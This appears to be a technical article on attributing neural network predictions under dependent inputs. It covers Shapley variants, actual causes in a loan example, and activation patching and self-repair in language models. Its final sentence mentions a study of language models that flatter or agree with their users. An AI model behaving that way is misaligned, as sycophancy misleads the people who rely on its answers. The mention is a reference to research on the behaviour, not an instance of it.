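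A variant called the asymmetric Shapley value uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the season affects the temperature, the season scores 0.8 and the temperature 0.2. Adding a causal link that has no effect can change these scores. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins shows heads. When it outputs 1, each coin scores ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second, the first coin's asymmetric score changes to 0 and the second's to ½.

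Reddy and colleagues point out that even symmetric causal scores differ from the causal effects a real-world experiment would measure. In the bicycle example, changing the season from 0 to 1 raises the expected output by 0.8, but the season's causal score is 0.4 because the temperature is already fixed in half the orders. Someone deciding whether to change an input in the world should therefore use its causal effect, and use a Shapley value only to divide up a prediction.

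### Inputs unlike the training data

Changing one of two correlated inputs can produce a combination that was absent from the training data. In the bicycle example, when x2 = 1, the temperature is between −0.4 and 2 on about 95 percent of days. Marginal scores are computed using temperatures drawn from the overall distribution, and 37 percent of those fall outside this range. The average causal effect of Chattopadhyay and colleagues can rely even more on unusual combinations, because it gives values at the ends of an input's range the same weight as common ones.

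The network's output for such a combination is well defined, but the training data may barely constrain it. If x1 and x2 are equal in every training example, the four functions below fit the data equally well, and which one the network learns depends on factors such as its initial weights.

| Function | Marginal scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
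| x2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 11·x1 − 10·x2 | (11, −10) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The marginal scores correctly show that these are different functions. The differences matter if the inputs might stop being equal, for example because a sensor fails or an applicant changes one entry on a form. If the inputs will stay equal, the differences don't matter in practice, and the large scores in the last row may alarm someone for no reason. A tester can train several networks that predict equally well and compare their marginal scores. If the scores vary widely, the data did not determine them.

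As with fertiliser and water, the tester can also use a narrower range, here varying x1 only between about −0.4 and 2 while x2 is 1. If the inputs are always equal, x1 can only be 1 when x2 is 1, so the tester cannot vary it separately.

Causal scores can have the same problem. The bicycle model of Heskes and colleagues represents the date by two numbers, the cosine and sine of the time of year. They assume a common cause links the two, so setting the cosine leaves the distribution of the sine unchanged. On 1 July the cosine is 1 and the sine must be 0, but their method also pairs this cosine with other values of the sine, and those pairs correspond to no date.

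### Crediting each input with what it adds

In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) separate what an input adds from what it inherits from its causes. They compare this to a relay race in which the first runner hands over late and the second, who loses more time, is responsible only for the additional delay.

In SCM terms, they give each input credit for the influence of its own exogenous variable. An input's score is the share of the output's variance that this variable explains, averaged over different sets of exogenous variables that are already known. Suppose the season (x2) affects the temperature (x1) in the bicycle example, so that x1 = 0.8·x2 + 0.6·U1, where U1 is independent of x2 and has variance 1. The season then accounts for 0.8² = 64 percent of the output's variance, and the temperature itself accounts for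 the remaining 36 percent. If the temperature affects the season instead, the temperature gets 100 percent. Unlike a Shapley value for a single day, this score describes the network's behaviour over all days.

The method requires a known acyclic causal graph, independent exogenous variables and no hidden common causes. Saha and colleagues learn the equations with a normalising flow, a network that can convert the exogenous variables to the inputs and back. If all the inputs are independent, the scores can be calculated from Sobol' indices, an older way of dividing a function's variance among its inputs and their interactions.

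They compared the scores with those from seven other methods on three datasets. For each method, they set the inputs with low scores to zero and measured how much the output changed. A smaller change counts as better.

| Dataset | Intrinsic scores | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 0.252 | 0.272 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants in the US) | 0.517 | 0.548 |

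On the artificial data, all but one of the methods had the same result, so the test could hardly distinguish between them. On the other datasets, the intrinsic scores did 6 to 7 percent better. But the test sets some inputs to zero while keeping the others, so it measures how the network responds when inputs change separately, often in unnatural combinations, rather than whether the scores correctly separate inherited from added influence.

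Saha and colleagues also give a questionable explanation for the near-zero score of an input W in the artificial data. They say the score is expected because W affects the outcome only through other inputs. But by their own definition, such an input can have a high score, as the season does in the bicycle example.

### Suppressor variables

An input can have a high score even if it is unrelated to what the network predicts. Suppose a network has to predict z from x1 = z + d and x2 = d, where z and d are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction is x1 − x2, which equals z. x2 is independent of z, but the network needs it to remove d from x1. Without x2, the best prediction is x1/2, with a mean squared error of ½.

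An input like x2 is called a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses this example with the signs changed. It also describes a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure normally rises with age, a network may use age to work out whether a patient's blood pressure is unusually high for their age.

All three versions of the Shapley value can give suppressors a score. If z = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, and the output is 1.

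| Version | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Causal (x2 affects x1) | 2 | −1 |

Raising d in the world would not change the output, because x1 and x2 would rise by the same amount. The causal score of x2 is still −1, because in one of the two orders x1 is already fixed when x2 changes. The intrinsic scores of Saha and colleagues are an exception. With the correct graph, they give x1 all of the credit and x2 none, because the output does not vary with d.

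Haufe and colleagues list eleven popular methods and measures that give suppressors a non-zero score, including Integrated Gradients and marginal and conditional SHAP. They argue that a non-zero score should imply a statistical association between the input and the target, and that methods without this property are unreliable for checking models, making scientific discoveries or choosing interventions. For example, a hiring model may use an applicant's sex to remove the influence of sex from another input, so a high score for sex does not prove that the model discriminates.

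This requirement is too strict if the question is only whether the network uses an input. The network uses x2, and a developer who deleted it because of its zero score would make the predictions worse. For the same reason, an ablation test cannot identify suppressors.

Haufe and colleagues recommend methods that relate each input separately to the model's output. In the example, x2 is uncorrelated with the output and gets a score of zero. But in the bicycle example, the same approach gives x2 a score of 0.8, although the network does not use it. No single score can show both what the network uses and what is related to the target.

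Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, warns that explanation methods can also rate a variable as unimportant when it is strongly correlated with the outcome. If smoking affects a disease only through lung damage, a network given a precise measure of the damage can predict the disease without data on smoking. A marginal score of zero for smoking would correctly describe the network, but a doctor could mistake it for evidence that smoking is harmless. To find relevant variables, Vowels suggests measuring each variable's association with the outcome directly or using methods for discovering causal graphs.

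### Scores for groups of inputs

To measure the combined effect of several inputs, the tester can treat them as one variable and give the group a single score. The Shapley formula stays the same, with groups in place of single inputs. Grouping also reduces computation. For example, putting 20 inputs into five groups reduces the number of possible subsets from about a million to 32.

A group's score can differ from the sum of its members' separate scores. Suppose the output is x1·x3, where x1 and x3 are independent with mean 0, and both equal 1 in this case. Each scores ½. Now add an input x2 that always equals x1. The conditional scores become 1/6 for x1, 1/6 for x2 and 2/3 for x3. Adding x2 has moved credit to x3, although the network's function is the same. Treating x1 and x2 as a group gives the pair a score of ½ and returns x3 to ½.

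The Owen value, also from game theory, divides a group's score among its members. It uses only orders in which the members of each group are consecutive. Here it gives ¼ to x1, ¼ to x2 and ½ to x3. Dividing the score makes the choice between versions matter again, since the marginal Owen values are ½, 0 and ½.

Some inputs belong in one group because they together encode a single value, so nobody could change one of them alone. Examples are the cosine and sine of the date, or several columns that encode one answer on a form. For other inputs, the earlier advice on choosing set variables applies. A tester who groups inputs by correlation strength also has to pick an arbitrary threshold.

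A group score can hide large effects that cancel. In the suppressor example, the marginal scores of 3 and −2 combine into a group score of 1, which doesn't show that the network subtracts one input from the other. A network may also rely heavily on one personal detail even when the group of personal details has a low score. The tester should therefore also vary the members separately wherever the data contain suitable combinations.

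Grouping does not remove dependence between groups. In the bicycle example, the pair scores 1 in every version because it contains all of the network's inputs. If the network also took humidity as an input, and humidity was correlated with temperature, the pair's score could again depend on whether the tester chose the marginal, conditional or causal version.

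## Finding the actual causes of one prediction when inputs depend on each other

A bank that uses a network to reject an applicant may want to know which facts about that applicant led to the rejection. Shapley values give every input a score. Another approach is to look for actual causes, which are the smallest sets of facts that made the difference in this one case. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causes in terms of SCMs in 2005, and Halpern modified the definition in 2015. The modified definition works for dependent inputs. Assuming that the inputs are causally independent makes the search much easier, but can change which causes the search finds.

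### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The definition starts from an SCM M and a context u, which is one assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. The outcome φ is a statement such as "the network classifies this applicant as high risk". A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of φ in context u if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in context u.
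- AC2: There are different values x′ for X, and a set W of other endogenous variables, such that φ becomes false when someone sets X to x′ and holds W at its actual values w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model and context, the square brackets contain an intervention, and ¬ means "not". The set W is called the contingency. When W is empty, AC2 reduces to the but-for test, which asks whether φ would have been false if X had not been equal to x.

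This definition does not depend on whether the exogenous variables are independent, because it does not use P(U). The tester still needs to know the context, which is not always in the records. In the earlier course example, whether a particular student failed to pass because they stayed out depends on whether that student could have passed, and the records of students who stayed out do not show this.

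### Causes with several members

An actual cause can be a conjunction of several variables. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe three voters, A, B and C, who decide independently whether to vote for a candidate or abstain. The candidate needs one vote to win. If A and C vote for the candidate and B abstains, changing only A's vote or only C's vote doesn't change the result. Changing both makes the candidate lose, so the actual cause of the victory is the pair {A, C}.

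Under the 2005 definition, A's vote would be a cause by itself, because a tester could imagine that C had abstained. The modified definition allows a tester to hold other variables only at their actual values, and C actually voted. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) notes that causes under the older definition are always single variables, which can hide how features combine, and uses minimal but-for causes instead. The two definitions differ partly in wording, since Halpern also counts each part of a cause as a cause. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adopts this convention.

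An analyst chooses a set variable before looking at any particular case, but the variables in a conjunction depend on the context. If only A votes, the cause is {A}, and if all three vote, it is {A, B, C}. The members of a conjunction also keep their separate equations, and two causes of the same outcome can overlap, unlike the groups in a partition. AC3 removes irrelevant members from a conjunction, but it cannot remove X1 from the set variable (X1, X2) when only X2 affects the outcome.

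### What causal independence lets a tester skip

Chockler and Halpern apply causal independence to whole sets of variables: in every context, setting some of them must leave the others unchanged. They use this property to simplify the search for what they call a sufficient cause, a set X = x that meets four conditions:

- SC1: X = x and φ are both true in the actual context.
- SC2: At least one member of X is part of an actual cause of φ.
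- SC3: Setting X to x makes φ true in every context.
- SC4: No smaller part of X satisfies the other three conditions.

SC2 is laborious to check because it requires searching over other variables and contingencies. According to Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1, a tester can skip this check if X belongs to a set of inputs that meets four requirements. The inputs must be causally independent, every combination of their values must occur in some context, they must include all the direct causes of the outcome, and some combination of their values must make φ false.

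The proof starts from the actual input and takes a smallest set of changes that makes φ false. At least one of the changed variables must be in X, because SC3 guarantees φ while X keeps its values. The changed variables together form an actual cause. They satisfy AC2 with an empty contingency, and no smaller subset of them satisfies it, because under causal independence, holding other inputs at their actual values makes no difference. The second requirement concerns which combinations of values are possible, not how often they occur, so correlated inputs can meet it.

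The shortcut can fail if one input affects another. Suppose A copies B, C is 1 if either of them is 1, and all three equal 1. Setting A to 1 guarantees that C = 1, so A = 1 satisfies SC1 and SC3, and it is minimal. But A is not part of any actual cause. Changing A alone leaves B, and therefore C, at 1. Changing B also changes A and makes C equal 0, so {B} is an actual cause and {A, B} is not minimal. If neither input affected the other, {A, B} would be the actual cause.

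### Two coupled pixels

Many explanation methods for classifiers use only the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern show that this is reasonable when the inputs are causally independent, and give an example with two coupled pixels where it fails. Each pixel has its own power supply. The first is on whenever it has power, and the second is on if it has power and the first is off. A classifier outputs "active" if either pixel is on.

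The example has the same structure as a story by the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. The paper uses the variables of that story, where BT means that Billy throws, SH that Suzy's rock hits and BH that Billy's rock hits. (The printed equation for BH has a slip that makes BH depend on itself; it should read BH = BT ∧ ¬SH.)

If both pixels have power, the first is on and the second is off. Cutting the first pixel's power switches the second one on, so the output stays "active" and the first pixel's power fails the but-for test. But if the tester also holds the second pixel off, as it actually was, the output changes. The first pixel's power is therefore an actual cause, with the second pixel as the contingency.

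A tool that masks the first pixel in a stored image would also identify it as important, because masking leaves the second pixel off. Overwriting some inputs and leaving the rest as recorded amounts to applying AC2 with all the other inputs in W. Any set of changes that flips a prediction this way satisfies AC1 and AC2, whatever the causal relations among the inputs. The only condition it can fail is AC3, which it fails if changing fewer inputs would have flipped the prediction once their effects on other inputs are included.

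### Whether pixels affect each other

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that treating pixels as causally independent is accurate, not just a convenient approximation. A classifier works on data, where changing some pixels does not change the others, however strongly they are correlated. They point to test images made by laying coloured patches over ordinary photographs; the patched images are still valid images.

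They make an exception for models that claim to learn causes as well as correlations, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict human concepts from an image and then classify the image from those concepts. Assuming independence may give inaccurate results for these models. For example, if the concepts are "has wings" and "is flying", someone who sets the first to false would expect the second to change too.

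Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the original classification when all other pixels are masked. They prove that the contingency is unnecessary if pixels are independent, so a computer can check whether a single pixel is a cause in polynomial time. In general, deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete. The problem remains intractable for sets of pixels, so their tool, ReX, approximates explanations by repeatedly dividing the image into smaller regions. These explanations cover 3 to 5 percent of the image on average.

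Chockler and Halpern had been more cautious, writing that there may well be causal connections between pixels and that no current method dealt with them. Both positions are defensible, depending on whether the question is about the network's input or about the world. Masking a cat in a stored photograph leaves its shadow in place, but removing the cat from the room would also remove the shadow.

For tabular data, such as a loan application, the assumption is harder to defend as true. Biradar and colleagues make it anyway because the true causal relations are usually unknown, and they accept some loss of generality.

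### A loan application with dependent features

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, a preprint from August 2026, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) search for actual causes without assuming that inputs are independent. An SCM describes how the inputs affect each other, and the network turns the inputs into a prediction. In their running example, a network predicts whether a loan applicant will default. All five features are 0 or 1:

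- high income: X1 ← U1
- high expenses: X3 ← X1 ⊕ U3
- negative cashflow: X2 ← (X3 ∧ ¬X1) ⊕ U2
- has a guarantor: X5 ← U5
- unsecured exposure: X4 ← (X2 ∧ ¬X5) ⊕ U4

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊕ means "exactly one of the two", so an exogenous value of 1 reverses the result of the rule before it. We can also work out the context from the five features, because each exogenous value is 0 if its feature follows its rule and 1 if it doesn't.

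The first applicant has the context (U1, …, U5) = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). They have high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network's risk score is 0.66, and the bank treats any score of 0.5 or more as high risk. The table shows the interventions that matter most.

| Set | Hold fixed | Resulting (X1, X2, X3, X4, X5) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
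| High expenses to 0 | Nothing | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | Low risk (0.41) |
| Negative cashflow to 0 | Nothing | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | High risk |
| Negative cashflow to 0 | Unsecured exposure at 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | Low risk |
| High income to 0 | Nothing | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | High risk |

High expenses are a cause with no contingency. Removing them does not change cashflow, because the rule links expenses to cashflow only when income is not high. This applicant's exposure is the opposite of what the rule gives, so removing negative cashflow creates unsecured exposure and the risk stays high. If exposure is held at its actual value of 0, removing negative cashflow changes the prediction, so negative cashflow is also a cause, with {unsecured exposure} as the contingency. There are no other minimal causes, because changing income, exposure or the guarantor, alone or together, never brings the score below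 0.5, whatever else the tester holds fixed.

Chockler and colleagues quote a measure called the degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of variables in the smallest combination of cause and contingency. It gives high expenses a value of 1 and negative cashflow a value of ½.

A tester who assumed independence would have found the same two causes for this applicant. Overwriting negative cashflow and leaving the other inputs as recorded produces the third row of the table. With the SCM, the tester also learns that an applicant who actually improved their cashflow would still be high risk unless something kept their exposure secured.

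For a second applicant, using the SCM changes which inputs count as causes. This person has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither high income nor negative cashflow. The network again predicts high risk.

| | Minimal causes |
|---|---|
| With the SCM | {income}; {expenses, exposure}, holding cashflow fixed |
| Assuming independence | {income, expenses}; {income, exposure}; {expenses, exposure} |

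In this applicant's context, a high income would remove the high expenses, and the two changes together make the prediction low risk, so income is a cause by itself. If the inputs are assumed to be independent, the tester has to change expenses separately, so income appears as a cause only when paired with another input. Both pairs that contain income satisfy AC2 in the SCM but fail AC3.

### Searching without checking every combination

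Each variable can belong to the cause, stay at its actual value or follow its equation. With n variables there are up to 3ⁿ combinations, which is about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 variables. The algorithm of Strobel and colleagues avoids checking them one at a time:

1. Take candidate causes in order of size, and skip any that contain a cause already found. This secures minimality.
2. Reverse the candidate's values and leave open whether each other variable follows its equation or stays fixed.
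3. Calculate an interval of possible values for every variable, then an interval that is certain to contain the network's output.
4. If the whole interval counts as the original outcome, discard that group of combinations. If none of it does, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, settle one of the open variables both ways and repeat step 3 for each.

When the candidate cause was the first applicant's high income, the first interval ran from 0.08 to 1.00, which was inconclusive. After the algorithm considered both options for cashflow and for expenses, all four intervals were at or above 0.5, so it discarded the candidate.

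With a three-minute limit, the algorithm finished every run on random models with up to 28 variables. Checking every combination worked with up to 20 variables and always timed out with 22 or more. The two methods found the same causes whenever both finished. About 40 percent of the causes contained more than eight variables, which would make them hard for a person to use.

### How much the independence assumption changes

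Strobel and colleagues measured the effect of assuming independence on the same random models. Each variable combines its parents with AND or OR, and a network learns to approximate a random function of the variables. The outcome to explain is that the network's output lies within 0.3 of its actual value. They ran the search once with the SCM and once after deleting all arrows between the inputs, then checked the second set of causes against the true equations. Both searches finished on 111 of the 135 cases.

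Assuming independence produced 59 percent more causes, and these were 20 percent larger on average. Only 33 percent of the true minimal causes were among them. Of the 15,776 causes found under independence, 20.7 percent matched a true minimal cause, 74.3 percent were valid but not minimal, and 5.0 percent were, in the paper's term, spurious. Most of the mismatches arise as in the case of the second loan applicant, where a smaller change would have been enough because it affects other inputs.

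These percentages pool the causes from all cases, so cases with many causes dominate them. The runs that finished with the SCM averaged about 95 causes, but nearly a third had one or none. The models are also random, so the figures may not carry over to networks and data that people use in practice.

In a case study closer to practice, Strobel and colleagues trained a network on US government data to predict which decisions about households' food assistance contain an error, so that officials could choose cases to review. They built the SCM from the federal eligibility rules. Ten of its 20 variables are basic facts, such as whether a household has an elderly member. The other ten, such as whether the household passes the asset test, follow from these facts by definition. The households the network flagged in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles, and the comparison uses all 11.

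The median number of causes per profile was 23 with the SCM and 50 under independence. Of the 1,118 causes found under independence, 14.8 percent matched a cause from the SCM and 14.9 percent were spurious. A cause counted as spurious if the household stayed flagged after the named features changed and the derived features adjusted to them.

This check is stricter than AC2, which also lets the tester hold the derived features at their actual values. Holding them there recreates the input that flipped the prediction under independence, so all these "spurious" causes satisfy AC1 and AC2 and can fail only minimality. The same applies to the 5.0 percent in the random models. For the second loan applicant, the algorithm correctly reports {expenses, exposure} as an actual cause, with cashflow held fixed. That set would fail the stricter check, because cashflow would turn negative and the risk would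 stay high. The 14.9 percent figure therefore measures how often changing the named features would not change the prediction when the derived features change with them, which matters to someone who wants to act on an explanation.

The stricter check makes sense when some features follow from others by definition. Nobody can add an elderly member to a household and keep "has an elderly or disabled member" false, but AC2 as written allows this contingency. The search can also return a derived feature such as "eligible" as a cause, although a caseworker could change it only by changing the underlying facts. Users can exclude derived features from the candidate causes, but the algorithm may still hold them fixed. A tester who wants realistic explanations must also exclude them from the contingencies.

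The network in the case study was also weak, classifying 62.8 percent of the test households correctly, compared with 60.3 percent for always choosing the more common answer. This does not undermine the comparison between the two searches, but the causes explain why the network flagged households and are little evidence of why officials make errors.

The method requires Boolean variables, so a tester has to reduce a quantity such as income to "high" or "not high", and the causes may depend on the threshold. With continuous variables, the search is no longer finite, and the tester would have to decide which changes count. The method also takes the SCM as given, so its guarantee of finding every minimal cause applies only to that model. The food-assistance SCM, for example, leaves out deductions and state waivers. A tester who doubts the SCM can repeat the search with other plausible models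 and see which causes remain. The sets found under independence are still useful when the SCM is in doubt, as long as the tester presents them as changes to the network's input that would flip the prediction, not as the smallest changes needed in the world.

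## Intervening on hidden activations that interact

Unlike the pixels of a stored image, a network's hidden activations affect each other from one layer to the next. They can also stand in for each other, so that the output changes only after a tester removes several of them. A tester who ablates one component at a time may then find no effect and wrongly conclude that none of the components matters. (A component can be any part of the network whose activation a tester can overwrite, such as a neuron or an attention head, the part of a language model that copies information from earlier words to later ones.)

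### Testing two components

To find out whether components a and b interact, run the network four times on the same input and record the output f:

1. Leave both components alone. This gives f(1,1).
2. Ablate only b. This gives f(1,0).
3. Ablate only a. This gives f(0,1).
4. Ablate both. This gives f(0,0).

The interaction is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

This is the calculation from the factorial design, with 1 for a component left alone and 0 for an ablated one. It equals the sum of the two single effects minus the joint effect. Suppose a and b are both 1 on some input and ablation sets them to 0:

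| Output | Effect of ablating a | Effect of ablating b | Effect of ablating both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = a OR b | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| y = a AND b | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| y = a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The interaction is negative for OR because removing one component has no effect while the other remains. It is positive for AND because removing either component has the same effect as removing both.

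Correlation between a and b does not create an interaction, as the earlier example of two copies of one coin toss showed. In y = a + b, the interaction is 0 on every input, however strongly a and b are correlated. But correlation can change the average size of an existing interaction. In y = a OR b, the interaction is −1 when a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. It averages −0.25 if a and b are independent fair coins and −0.5 if they copy the same fair coin. Interactions with opposite signs on different inputs can cancel in an average, just as single effects can.

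The measured interaction depends on how the tester measures the output. Suppose a network answers yes or no, and two components each add 2 to the logit for "yes", the score that the network converts into a probability. If the logit is 0 without them, the interaction is 0 in logits but 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.5 = −0.28 in probabilities, which looks like partial redundancy.

The sign convention also varies between papers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) define the interaction between two components as the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, which has the opposite sign to the formula above. All figures below follow the formula above.

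### Removing a component and restoring it

In the OR example, ablating a does nothing while b is on. If both are off and the tester restores a, the output rises from 0 to 1. In the AND example, ablating a lowers the output by 1, but restoring it while b is off does nothing.

Researchers make the same comparison with pairs of inputs. In noising, they run the network on a clean input and patch in one component's activation from a corrupted input. In denoising, they run it on the corrupted input and patch in the component's clean activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, attributed differences between the two results to AND and OR structures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the noising effect minus the denoising effect is exactly the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it, so a in the formula is the component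 and b is the rest of the network.

They tested this on indirect object identification, in which a language model should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, a few "name mover" heads write the right name to the output. For the strongest of them, head 9 in layer 9, the denoising effect was 2.575 and the noising effect only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. This head ranks first by denoising effect but twelfth by noising effect.

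Denoising misses nine other heads, which detect the repeated name. They rank between 2 and 26 under noising, but between 19 and 139 under denoising. The corrupted prompts contain three different names, so these heads have no repetition to detect, and restoring one of them does little unless the heads that use its output are also active. All 36 pairwise interactions between these nine heads and the four that pass on their information are positive, with a maximum of 0.503.

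In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues (2026) examined 45 pairs of heads on the same task. They scored synergy and redundancy separately so that one could not cancel the other. The strongest synergy was between some of the same groups, and single-head patching nearly missed head 9 in layer 9.

Interaction can reverse the effect of a whole group of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 118 heads outside the known 26-head circuit, and the logit difference fell by 1.44. With the circuit already patched, patching the same 118 heads raised it by 1.08. Patching all 144 heads therefore lowered the logit difference by less (3.68) than patching the 26 alone (4.75).

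### Total and direct effects

The four-run test becomes ambiguous when one component feeds another. Let a = 1, b ← 1 − a and y ← a + b. Normally b is 0 and y is 1. If the tester ablates a to 0, b rises to 1 and y stays at 1, so the total effect of a is 0. If the tester also holds b at its original value of 0, y falls to 0, so the direct effect of a is 1.

The four runs give outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and an interaction of −1, the same as for OR, although the equation for y only adds a and b. To tell the two cases apart, we can do a fifth run in which we ablate a and overwrite b with its value from the untouched run. The output falls to 0 in the sequence but stays at 1 with OR, because there b does not depend on a.

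In a real network, an activation's direct effect depends on which other activations the tester freezes. *HydraHead* (2026) measures the direct effect of an attention head by freezing the outputs of all later attention layers. It lets the later MLPs, the blocks of neurons that process each word position separately, respond to the change. Its direct effects therefore include the MLPs' responses and could differ from the results of a test that freezes everything downstream.

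### Self-repair

When later components of a network offset part of the damage from an ablation, this is called self-repair. The sequence above is an extreme case, in which b offsets all of the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers of a language model on factual questions and found that another layer compensated. They also found that late MLPs reduce the score of the most likely next word. The effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would have been an obvious explanation.

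In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair in individual attention heads by comparing how much an ablation changed the output with how much it changed the head's direct contribution. Without self-repair, the two changes would be equal. Across a million tokens of text, the output changed less than the direct contribution for many heads in Pythia-1B, though the repair was usually incomplete. Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layer after them.

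Part of the explanation is normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Suppose two activations of 3 and 4 both favour the right answer, and normalisation scales them to a combined length of 1. They become 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 1.4. If the tester removes the 3, the 4 becomes 1. The sum falls by 0.4, not 0.6, although the second component's output before normalisation is still 4.

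Components that oppose the answer can also cause self-repair. If a = 1, b ← −0.4·a and y ← a + b, then ablating a to zero also removes b's opposition, so y falls by 0.6 instead of 1. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that two such heads account for 39 percent of the self-repair in GPT-2 small after three name mover heads are ablated.

When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers therefore lowers it by about 0.85 when these backups are held fixed, three times the drop when they are free to change. Freezing the backups removed 1.11 of direct contribution but lowered the logit difference by only half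 of that, so other parts of the network apparently made up for the rest. Ablating the name movers and backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects, which means a negative interaction.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the name movers, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal caused similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the method does not simply find heads that become important after any damage. Evidence beyond this one circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, growth in effect correlated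 positively with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Whether a head counts as a backup may depend on the test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the four documented backups that behave most like name movers. Patching the name movers changed the effect of three of these backups by 0.02 or less. Other backups changed more, including one whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and another that went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with values from another prompt, whereas Gong and colleagues describe ablation as setting a component's contribution to zero. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

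#### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" components are active all along, not only after another component fails. They studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one fact, such as an attribute. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the difference between the verdicts on the two statements.

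Ahmad and colleagues changed these core neurons in steps instead of deleting them. A dose of 1 leaves a neuron at its natural value, −1 gives it the value from the partner statement, and 0 puts it halfway between. At each dose, they measured how much a later component supported the verdict. A component that switches on after a failure would show a flat line and then a sudden rise, while one that always responds in proportion to the core would show a straight line.

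Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded reliably to the dose, and that 52 of these pushed more towards the right verdict as the core's signal weakened. Straight lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance depending on the model. One neuron in Gemma went from lowering the verdict score by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as they increased the disturbance to doses well beyond −1.

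This is good evidence that these components respond gradually, but not that a single mechanism is behind all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and they used one task with a one-word answer. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line. They also attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they audited to normalisation. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth. Normalisation therefore seems to be a small part of the explanation in both cases.

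### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these findings to two old problems in the philosophy of causation.

The OR example is a case of overdetermination, in which each of several causes would be enough without the others. As in the earlier example of two votes for a candidate who needs only one, the actual cause is the pair {a, b}, not either member alone. Mueller treats backup heads as a different problem, preemption, in which one cause prevents another from having its effect. For example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would break it. A tester can find a preempted cause by removing a component already known to matter and testing the rest again, as Gong and colleagues do. With overdetermination, removing any one cause has no effect, so the tester doesn't know which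 component to remove first.

Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had shown pure overdetermination in a large language model, since similar components usually add to each other's effects and so remain detectable. Later studies have found groups of components that come closer to it. For example, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of language models that flatter or agree with their users, identifies three attention heads that can substitute for each other.

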